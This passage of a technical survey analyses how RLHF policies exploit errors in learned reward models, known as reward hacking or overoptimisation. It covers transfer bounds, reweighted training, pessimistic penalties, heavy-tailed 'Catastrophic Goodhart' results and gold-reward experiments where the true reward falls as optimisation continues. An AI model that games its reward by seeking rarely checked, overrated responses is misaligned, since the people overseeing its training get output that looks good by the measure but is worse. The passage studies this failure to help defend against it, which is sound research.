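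| 64 | 3.17 | 5.68 | 4.26 | 2.96 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 22.6 | 17.0 | 12.0 | 1.83 | 1.98 |

With thin tails, a guarantee remains possible at N = 1,024. But a bound on the preference loss does not determine s, because it limits the mean squared error, while s depends on exponential moments, which rare large errors can dominate. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in a million by 2 and scores all the others exactly. The standard deviation of its error is 0.002, but the smallest valid s is 0.38, 190 times as large. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has only an 18% chance of containing any of these overrated responses.

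A limit on the rewards gives some control over s, but not enough. If true and learned rewards both lie between −1 and 1, errors span a range of at most 4, and Hoeffding's lemma gives s = 2 without any data. The error bound then reaches 2 at 0.5 nats. Combining the range with the variance is slightly better. By Bernstein's inequality, the error is sub-gamma, a class with somewhat heavier tails than sub-Gaussian, and Mroueh's corresponding inequality gives

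learned gain − true gain ≤ Δ √KL + (4/3) KL.

With Δ = 0.75, this bound reaches 2 at a KL divergence of 0.95 nats. It depends on the policy only through the KL divergence, so unlike the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, it covers every policy within the budget. As the comparisons improve, Δ shrinks but the second term stays the same.

Mroueh also considers a reward model whose error is at most ε on every response. The error in the gain is then at most 2ε for any policy, including the optimised one. But comparisons drawn from the reference policy cannot establish that limit for responses that rarely appear in them, unless the reward has some known structure.

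### Linear rewards and feature coverage

A linear reward has this kind of structure, because the same weights determine the errors on all responses. If the true and learned weight vectors differ by a, the error in the gain is ⟨a, v⟩, where v is the average feature vector under π minus that under π_ref. Let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over training pairs, where d is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. Then Δ² = aᵀΣa, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

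learned gain − true gain ≤ √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) × Δ.

The coefficient now depends on how far the policy moves the average features, relative to how much those features vary in the comparisons. Suppose each response has independent standard normal features, the learned weights have norm 1 and β = 1/3. The optimal policy moves the average features by 3 in the direction of the learned weights, which gives a learned gain of 3 and a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. The feature coefficient is 2.12, compared with 90 for the density-ratio coefficient C. With Δ = 0.75, the true gain is therefore at least 1.41. The sub-Gaussian bound gives the same lower bound, because a linear error on normal features is normal.

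If the training pairs never differ in some feature that the policy changes, the coefficient is infinite. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be linear in the same features. Suppose longer answers are better up to a point and worse after that. A reward that is linear in length can fit the reference policy's short answers well and still score the long ones incorrectly.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, use a different notion of feature coverage to study the policy optimisation stage. They assume the true rewards are available, so their sample size n is the number of prompts rather than comparisons. They ask whether a policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward on n training prompts also does well on new prompts.

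Their proof uses algorithmic stability. If no single training prompt has much influence on the learned policy, the policy's average objective is similar on training prompts and new ones. Stability would usually fail in directions of feature space that the training prompts do not cover. Li and colleagues therefore assume that every feature vector lies in the span of the features that vary in training, apart from a residual of length at most order 1/n. Under this assumption, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, but its constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance and can be very large if the training prompts barely cover some direction.

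For policies found by gradient ascent, the bound has an extra term of order T^(−1/4) after T steps, or T^(−1/8) if the ascent is stochastic. Reducing this term to order 1/√n takes on the order of n² steps with full gradients and n⁴ with stochastic ones. With InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, that is about a billion and 10^18 steps, respectively. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at a rate consistent with the predicted 1/√n.

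If engineers replaced the true reward with a learned one, the theorem would show that the policy is close to optimal for the learned reward on new prompts. They would still need a change-of-measure bound to limit the error in that reward.

### Three errors in one bound

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, combine both stages. Engineers estimate a policy's penalised reward from n prompts with K sampled responses each. They use the learned reward and often clip the log-ratio log ρ to lie between −τ and τ, because a few extreme values can make the estimate unstable. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate differs from the true penalised reward of a fixed policy by at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − δ:

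- The sampling error is (1 + 2βτ) [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))].
- The reward-shift error is C times the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the training distribution.
- The clipping error is β times the average amount by which |log ρ| exceeds τ under the optimised policy.

With 10,000 prompts, 4 responses per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.044. If the reward model's error is 0.1, the reward-shift error is 0.27 for best-of-14 and 2.26 for best-of-1,024, which is more than twice the largest possible reward. Evaluating on more prompts reduces only the sampling error, so engineers can easily get a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

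Choosing the policy after seeing the evaluation data loosens the bound only slightly. Tang and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayes version in which picking the best of M fixed checkpoints adds log M under the roots in the sampling error. The reward-shift term depends only on the checkpoint chosen.

The distribution of prompts can shift as well as the policy. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most a prompt coefficient times a worst-case response coefficient. If users ask only about a topic that made up 4% of the labelled prompts, the prompt coefficient is 5 even before the policy is optimised.

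The theorem also helps in choosing the clipping threshold τ and the number of responses to sample per prompt. Raising τ increases the sampling error and reduces the clipping error, and the best threshold in the example clips the most extreme 4.4% of log-ratios. If processing a new prompt takes 8 times as much compute as generating another response, the bound is smallest with 4 responses per prompt.

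The theorem provides no such rule for the number of preference labels because it takes the reward model's error as given. This error cannot be measured directly from preference data, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. They define it with absolute rewards, so adding a constant to r̂ would change the error without affecting any comparison. The paired inequality avoids this problem for the policy's gain over the reference policy, and the bounds from the preceding sections supply Δ.

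### Reweighting the comparisons

Instead of paying for the change of distribution after training, engineers can try to correct for it during training. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the preference loss on each comparison by

w = ρ(y | x) ρ(y' | x),

the ratio of the probability that the optimised policy would have produced both responses to the probability that the reference policy did. The weighted average over the old comparisons is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on pairs from the optimised policy. No new labels are necessary, because how raters choose between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them.

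The reason for doing this is that the class may be misspecified, meaning it does not contain the true reward. In that case, ordinary training generally does not find the model that best fits the optimised policy's pairs. The estimated policy gradient is then also wrong, so RLHF may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons and training.

For example, suppose responses come in four lengths, coded 0 to 3, with true rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The reward model can only multiply the length by a constant. The reference policy produces lengths 0 and 1 with probability 0.4995 each and lengths 2 and 3 with probability 0.0005 each. Ordinary training on unlimited data gives a multiplier of about 0.98, so the model gives longer responses higher rewards. If optimisation leads to a policy that produces lengths 2 and 3 equally often, the best multiplier on its responses is −1. The learned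 reward therefore pushes this policy towards length 3, even though length 2 has the higher true reward.

Weighted training would find the correct multiplier, given enough data. But only the pairs that compare length 2 with length 3 show it. Each of these pairs has a weight of a million, and they make up one in two million comparisons, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has about a 5% chance of containing even one.

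The theorem by Ackermann and colleagues reflects this cost. If no weight exceeds W and no preference loss exceeds C_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss on the optimised policy's pairs is at most

4W R_n(M) + W C_max √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The proof repeats the one for unweighted comparisons. Multiplying the loss by a weight of at most W multiplies both its range and its Lipschitz constant by at most W, so W appears in both the McDiarmid step and the contraction step. For linear rewards with B = 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.044 nats if W = 1. Under best-of-4, each density ratio can reach 4, so W is 16 and the bound is 0.70 nats. This bound is vacuous, since a constant reward has an excess loss of at most 0.693 nats.

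Weighting only one response per pair would reduce W from N² to N for best-of-N. It would target pairs of one optimised and one reference response, which are the pairs that determine the gain. If the class contains r*, however, reweighting does not improve the guarantee. It multiplies the bound on the excess loss by W, and hence the bound on the error in the gain by √W. The unweighted route multiplies the latter bound by C, which is at most √W because E ρ² ≤ W × E ρ = W. The theoretical case for reweighting therefore depends on the class not containing r*.

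The usual measure of effective sample size, n divided by the average squared weight, is less pessimistic than a bound based on W. When both responses are weighted, the average squared weight is C⁴. For 100,000 comparisons, the effective sample size is about 1,500 under best-of-16 and less than one under best-of-1,024.

### Weights and the length of responses

For language models, W also grows with response length. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio is a product of token ratios. If each token is 1.05 times as likely under the optimised policy as under the reference policy, the ratio for a 300-token response is 1.05^300, or about 2 million. For a pair of such responses, the weight is about 5 trillion.

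The same problem occurs when engineers train a policy on responses from an older version of it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) shows that the exact correction at each token is the product of the ratios of all the tokens before it. Because this product is unstable, the paper's method replaces it with a biased substitute based on the smallest of those ratios.

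In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse weights of the form exp(reward/β), which are proportional to the density ratio of the optimal KL-regularised policy. They study numerical scores instead of comparisons. The inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions, and the true reward is an upper-bounded polynomial of the input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first learns this direction from weighted samples and then fits its output layer by weighted regression.

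Weighting can reduce the number of samples needed to find the hidden direction. If u is the position along that direction and the reward is −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3), ordinary gradient methods need on the order of d³ samples, while weighted training needs on the order of d, up to logarithmic factors. The temperature β for this stage only has to exceed a constant that doesn't depend on d. A lower temperature could concentrate the weight on a few misleading samples before the network has learned the right feature.

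After that stage, engineers can use a lower temperature for the final policy. This allows a higher reward, but the exponential weights amplify the errors in fitting the output layer, so only some temperatures give a useful guarantee. In practice, the weights have to come from an existing, imperfect reward model because observed scores are not available for every response. Higuchi and colleagues show that this adds error factors and narrows the range of usable temperatures.

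### Experiments with reweighted reward models

Ackermann and colleagues first tested their method, with exact weights on the comparisons, on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a bumpy true reward and a reward model with four hidden units. With ordinary training, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from the original data. Refitting the reward model to the same comparisons with new weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

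The language-model experiments used an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, a fixed function standing in for human judgement. It labelled the training comparisons and evaluated the final policies. The method alternates between refitting the learned reward model with new weights and training the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the KL penalty measures the distance from the latest policy instead of the original reference policy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold reward scored the policy's response above the reference response in the dataset.

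| Model and task | Reference policy | DPO | PPO | Reweighted, 2 rounds | Reweighted, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8 | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1 | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5 | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
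| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3 | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points for PPO and the reweighted method. The other rows use one seed each, and the 6.9B model was trained with GRPO, a related algorithm, instead of PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three rounds. The extra reward models increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

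These are large improvements, but they are weak evidence for the theorem because the weights in the language-model runs were almost equal. To control their variance, Ackermann and colleagues replaced w by

[w/(0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001.

The expression in brackets cannot exceed 10, so no comparison had a weight above 1.0023. A pair that the optimised policy is a trillion times less likely to produce than the reference policy would still have a weight of 0.97. The refitted reward model therefore minimised nearly the same loss as the original one. Stronger weighting made no clear difference either. Without the 0.9 and 0.1 mixture, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

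An ablation with one seed suggests that the KL penalty was a larger source of the improvement. PPO alone had a win rate of 59.6%. Measuring the penalty from the latest policy, while keeping the original reward model, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7% after three rounds. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but did not match the full method. The last 4.2 points of the full method's gain could come from the weights, from refitting the reward model, or from chance. A run that refits the reward model with equal weights would separate the first two explanations, but the ablation does not include one.

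## Failures the bounds permit, and what caution or new data can repair

The transfer bounds stop giving guarantees after a modest amount of optimisation. A better proof cannot fix this without further assumptions, because a reward model can satisfy every bound on ordinary comparisons and still fail almost as badly as the transfer bounds allow.

### A response that occurs once in a million

Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response with probability one in a million. These responses have a true reward of −1, the lowest possible, but the reward model gives them 1, the highest. All other responses have true rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly.

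A dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes, on average, about 0.2 comparisons with the rare kind of response, and 82% of such datasets include none. The error changes the reward difference by at most 2 on two pairs in a million, so it adds at most 0.000004 nats to the expected loss. Yet best-of-N with N = 1,000,000 selects the rare kind of response 63% of the time.

| N | KL (nats) | Chance of selecting the rare kind | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
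|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.0% | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 9.5% | 1.000 | 0.810 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63.2% | 1.000 | −0.264 |

The uniform generalisation bound holds in every row. It applies to pairs from the reference policy, where the model's loss is within 0.000004 nats of the minimum.

The change-of-measure inequality also still holds, and here it is nearly exact. The root-mean-square error in reward differences is 0.0028, and the coverage coefficient at N = 1,000,000 is 707. The centred bound therefore allows the learned gain to exceed the true gain by up to 1.41, and the actual excess is 1.26. Engineers couldn't have used this bound to predict the failure, because they wouldn't have known that the error was this small. In the running example, 100,000 comparisons could guarantee only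 that the error was at most 0.75.

A different way of fitting the reward would not help, because in the 82% of datasets without the rare kind of response, the comparisons would look the same if its true reward were 1. Only an assumption that connects rare responses to common ones can distinguish that case from the actual one.

### A feature that raters compare only once

Linear rewards make such a connection, but they can fail in a similar way if the data rarely vary one of the features. The case that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct, in which more data never removes the shortfall, is of this kind. It is compatible with their bound on the estimation error. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the maximum-likelihood weights, k the number of features and Σ, as before, the average of d dᵀ over the feature differences d in the training pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

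√((ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)) ≤ c κ √((k + log(1/δ))/n),

where κ is the curvature constant and c is a universal constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

The proof compares the curvature of the training loss with its slope at w*. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least 1/κ in every direction in which the training pairs vary. The fitted weights have a training loss no higher than that of w*, so the slope at w* must be steep enough to offset this curvature. But the slope is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size relative to Σ is only about √(k/n).

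The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the training pairs. It gives almost no weight to a direction in which the responses in those pairs rarely differ. In the example, one prompt has four possible responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
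| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Raters compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once, so only one comparison gives evidence about the first weight. In that comparison, raters choose B with probability 27%, although C is better. If they do, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the norm limit allows, to about 1.36 when n is large. The policy that maximises the learned reward then picks A, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of D. The average shortfall is therefore about 0.27 for large n. The error on the training pairs still shrinks like 1/√n, as the estimation bound requires.

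### Subtracting the uncertainty

The remedy in the same paper is pessimism, which judges each policy by the lowest average reward that is consistent with the estimation bound. Let u be the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector. The pessimistic value is then

learned reward − radius × √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u),

where the learned reward is also measured from the reference vector, and the radius is the right-hand side of the estimation bound. If Σ has no inverse, a small multiple of the identity matrix makes it invertible.

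Response D depends only on the second feature, which differs between the two responses in almost every comparison, so its penalty is about equal to the radius. The penalty for A is about √n times the radius and does not shrink as n grows. Suppose n = 100,000, the radius is 10/√n and C supplies the reference vector. The pessimistic values are then 0.07 for D, 0 for C and −8.5 for A, so the method correctly picks D.

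The general guarantee has a short proof. If the true weights satisfy the estimation bound, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of any other policy π*. The chosen policy therefore falls short of π* by at most twice the penalty for π*. The comparisons need to cover only the features of π*, because the penalty accounts for the chosen policy's own uncertainty. Under this coverage condition the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

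The choice of reference vector matters because comparisons identify only reward differences. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature never differs within a pair. Both responses would then have an unlimited penalty if it were measured from the zero vector. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

Pessimism based on the theoretical radius can be very cautious. In the four-response example, κ is about 288, so with c = 1 and δ = 0.05 the radius is 2.2 at n = 100,000. The method then picks C, which has no penalty, and typically needs about 50 million comparisons before it prefers D. It would also reject a rare response that really was excellent.

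Zhu, Jordan and Jiao acknowledge that the formula does not carry over directly to neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar penalty on a reward model's internal features, but replaces Σ with the covariance of the fine-tuned starting model's responses.

### Penalising the density ratio

Another form of pessimism needs no features. For any β > 0, the bound on the error in the gain satisfies

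C × Δ ≤ βC²/2 + Δ²/(2β),

where C is the coverage coefficient and Δ the root-mean-square error in reward differences. Engineers can subtract the first term during optimisation, since C² − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The last term is the same for every policy. Maximising the learned reward minus this penalty therefore maximises a lower bound on the true reward.

A KL penalty has no such guarantee, because a small KL divergence does not imply a small C. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty by changing one line of DPO. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy one hopes to match, whereas methods without pessimism generally need coverage of every policy that optimisation might produce.

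At the same β, a KL penalty restrains the rare response less than a chi-squared penalty does. If all ordinary responses to a prompt have a reward of 0 and the model still gives the one-in-a-million kind a reward of 1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05 produces the rare kind 99.8% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same β, it does so about 21 times in a million. This is because the density ratio grows exponentially with the learned reward under the KL penalty, but only linearly under the chi-squared penalty. The rare kind reaches a share of one half at β = 0.072 under the KL penalty and at about β = 0.000002 under the chi-squared penalty.

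For selection among sampled responses, Huang, Block and colleagues replace best-of-N with a pessimistic rule. It gives each response a weight of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1, and accepts responses with probability proportional to their weight. Up to constants, and with C* and ε defined as in their bound for best-of-N, the shortfall is at most

C*ε + βC*² + ε²/β.

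In the earlier example, where C* = 4 and ε = 0.01, setting β = 0.0025 gives 0.12, compared with 0.22 for best-of-N with the best choice of N.

This bound does not get worse as N grows. In the first example of this section, with β = 0.01, the rule has an average true reward of about 0.93 however many responses it draws. Best-of-1,000 has a higher average, 0.996, but an engineer who did not know about the rare kind would have no reason to stop at 1,000.

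### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL budget

When rewards are bounded, a small KL budget limits the damage from rare responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The probability of exploiting errors stays small if both the divergence and that probability under the reference policy are small. If a kind of response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, a budget of 1 nat allows that probability to rise to at most about 9.5%. An error of 2 on such responses then adds at most 0.19 to the average learned reward.

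Without a limit on rewards, this protection can disappear. A distribution is heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any positive KL budget, some policy has an average learned reward above the target and a KL divergence below the budget. If the true reward is light-tailed, its gain must approach zero as the divergence does, so almost all of the increase in learned reward is error.

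The construction raises the probability of an error above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant, and otherwise keeps the reference policy's proportions. In the table, c = 10 and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy.

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | KL (nats) | Increase in average error | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
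| 100 | 10^(−6) | 0.1 | 1.06 | 15 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−9) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−18) | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15 | 10,000 |

If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise its average by only 0.024. The coverage coefficient C increases down the table, so a limit on chi-squared divergence would exclude these policies.

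*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this remedy to Rényi divergences, which penalise large density ratios more strongly than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log C². If the probability of a reward larger than t falls roughly like exp(−t^θ), where θ below 1 means a heavy tail, then a fixed Rényi budget D limits the increase in the learned reward to order D^(1/θ). For best-of-N the limit is of order (log N)^(1/θ), so it avoids the unlimited inflation that a KL budget permits.

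These limits apply to the learned reward and do not ensure that the true reward improves. Zhang and colleagues also had to create heavy tails for their experiments by raising the magnitudes of the rewards to powers of up to 10. This preserves the order of the rewards, so it affects optimisation with a KL penalty but not best-of-N.

Light tails are safer, but they don't guarantee that optimising the learned reward will raise the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They also give an example in which the error depends on the true reward and this conclusion fails. The true reward is standard normal, and the model makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, but only on responses whose true reward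 is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. Yet as scores become extremely high, the average true reward of the responses that receive them approaches zero, because mediocre responses with large errors are much more common than excellent responses.

Later work shows that the form of the dependence between the true reward and the error matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the two are jointly normal, selecting for high scores still raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has the larger variance. It also constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the true reward is low, and selection then drives the true reward to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) introduced the distinction between harmful optimisation of this kind and optimisation that is merely useless,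 in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

### Comparisons from the current policy

Pessimism avoids responses that the data do not cover, whereas new comparisons can show whether those responses are good. In the opening example, if 100 best-of-1,000,000 outputs were each compared with an ordinary response, about 63 of the comparisons would include the rare kind of response. The reward model predicts that the rare response wins about 45 of these 63, but it would actually win about 18. Collecting 63 such comparisons by sampling only from the reference policy would take about 32 million pairs.

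Pairing a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy removes the coverage coefficient from the transfer bound. The error in the gain is then at most the root-mean-square error on these new pairs. This bound holds only for the policy that produced the responses, so each round of refitting and optimisation needs new human judgements.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the total loss from this process can stay bounded over any number of rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses to one prompt and a rater picks the best. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all comparisons so far and computes a new policy with a KL penalty towards the original reference policy. The total expected regret from choosing the response with the highest learned reward never exceeds a fixed constant.

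The theorem makes several strong assumptions:

- Raters follow the assumed choice model, and the true reward belongs to the model class.
- The class is compact, which implies that its rewards are bounded.
- Under every reward in the class, the best response leads all others by at least a fixed margin.
- The algorithm finds the exact minimum of the training loss in every round.

Under these assumptions, any reward that picks the wrong response often enough to matter must also have a noticeably higher expected loss. Enough comparisons rule out all such rewards, and regret then stops accumulating. The smallest such difference in loss determines how long this takes.

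The constant in Kang's bound on total regret can be very large. With pairs of responses, rewards between −1 and 1, a KL penalty of β = 1 and a smallest difference in loss of 0.1 nats, the bound is more than 270 million times the largest possible loss in one round. The bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference, and a response with a probability of one in a million can reduce that difference to about 0.000001 nats.

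The theorem also does not show that fresh comparisons are better than old ones. Kang also proves that with a fixed dataset from the reference policy, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The online proof uses a bounded reward and a KL penalty to keep the current policy from giving too little probability to any response the reference policy can produce. This step makes the constant in the online bound worse than the one for fixed data. In Kang's simulation, regret per round fell almost to zero within 100 rounds, but each prompt had only six possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. The simulation therefore could not test whether online collection finds rare errors sooner.

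### Why real errors may be milder

In the worst cases above, the reward model has a large error on the responses that optimisation will select. A trained network's scores on rare responses are more constrained, because the same weights also determine its scores on common ones. If a rare response combines features that raters have often compared, the model may score it accurately even though it never appeared in the data. The feature-coverage bound makes this precise for linear rewards, but for neural networks it is only a plausible hypothesis, with no comparable guarantee.

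Measured rewards also look less extreme than the heavy-tailed examples. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model and found a roughly normal distribution. They then searched for token sequences with very high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) likewise found that a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well on sampled mathematics problems, although the rest of the distribution was irregular.

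However, these tests measured the learned reward, not its error. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), correct answers have higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often vary more. Selecting for high scores can therefore fail even when the scores of both groups are normally distributed. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With normal distributions, 37% of answers that score above 2 are incorrect, rising to 74% of those that score above 4.

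Limited optimisation offers some protection too. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of sampling an overrated response, best-of-16 selects that response at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning starts from responses that the policy samples, so it may never reach some overrated ones. But it can approach them gradually by making their component phrases more likely.

The route that optimisation takes can also affect the result. In theory, resetting the reference policy several times during training should give the same optimal policy as a weaker KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that resets gave a significantly higher true reward, even though the learned reward was similar. The paper suggests that training dynamics favour regions where the reward model is more accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that the supporting theory assumes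 continuous actions and a smooth true reward, but a language model's discrete text doesn't guarantee either.

To show that real errors are mild, engineers would need human judgements of the highest-scoring responses. For example, they could draw 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and ask raters to compare the top-scoring response to each prompt with a random one. This would give 1,000 judgements about the top 0.1% of responses, whereas 1,000 ordinary comparisons would contain only about two such responses. If the reward model predicted the raters' choices equally well whether the top response was selected from 10, 100 or 1,000, its errors would not be growing as selection became stronger over that range.

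The test would have to include responses from trained policies and several reference policies. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compared 13 reward models and found that the reliability of the top scores depends on which language model wrote the responses. On a programming benchmark, its reliability index for the reward model Eurus 7B was 0.130 on responses from Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. A negative value indicates that the top scores are unreliable. The top-scoring wrong answers also tended to look polished, so raters would need to check whether an answer works, not just how it reads.

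## Experiments that optimise a learned reward and score it with a known one

Human judgements of highly optimised responses are scarce, because every new policy needs new ones. Researchers often avoid collecting them by replacing the raters with a fixed gold reward, as Ackermann and colleagues did. This also lets them vary the number of comparisons widely and measure how much optimisation increases the true reward for each number.

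### The gold-reward design

These experiments have four steps:

1. The reference policy writes pairs of responses, and the gold reward labels the better one in each pair.
2. A second model, usually a smaller one, learns a reward from these labels.
3. Best-of-N or reinforcement learning optimises the learned reward.
4. The gold reward scores the optimised responses.

The gold reward can score any response, so researchers can measure both the learned gain and the true gain at every stage of optimisation and see when they diverge. They could not determine this from any set of comparisons from the reference policy.

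These experiments leave out much of what makes human preferences difficult to learn. A gold reward is a single function, so it never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. It is also usually a neural network trained on text similar to the learned reward model's, so the two may share errors. If both score confident answers too highly, a shift towards such answers registers as an improvement.

Raters can also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' state can pass into the learned reward and then into the policy. Suppose that tired raters favour short answers, which adds 0.2 to the learned reward of a short answer relative to a long one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, this bias multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving the short answer over the long one by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This error would never arise in a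 gold-reward experiment, because a fixed function provides the preferences.

### How the gold reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs.

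The gold reward first rose with optimisation and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. With d = √KL, the following curves fitted the change in gold reward:

- For best-of-N, the gain is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, the gain is d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed its prediction for values up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

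The best-of-N formula has the same shape as the earlier guarantee based on Bernstein's inequality, which subtracts a multiple of √KL and a multiple of KL from the learned gain. If the learned gain is roughly proportional to d, the guaranteed true gain is a multiple of d minus a multiple of d². This similarity does not explain the experiment, because the bound describes a worst case.

Results for individual questions in the paper are much more erratic than the average curves. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter reward model chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado, which had a higher learned reward but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose a description of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55.

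If the gold reward and the errors in the learned reward are independent and normally distributed, the gold reward keeps rising with the learned reward, so such errors cannot explain its fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training comparisons, where the relation between the two rewards weakens.

Larger reward models reached higher peak scores, and their fitted constants changed smoothly with size. Standard complexity bounds show the opposite trend, since they usually become looser as a network grows.

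More comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β changed with data size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With 2,000 comparisons the validation loss was 0.686, close to the 0.693 of a constant reward. The high loss came from too few comparisons rather than too few training steps, since training on the same comparisons four times reduced it only to 0.684, whereas training once on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

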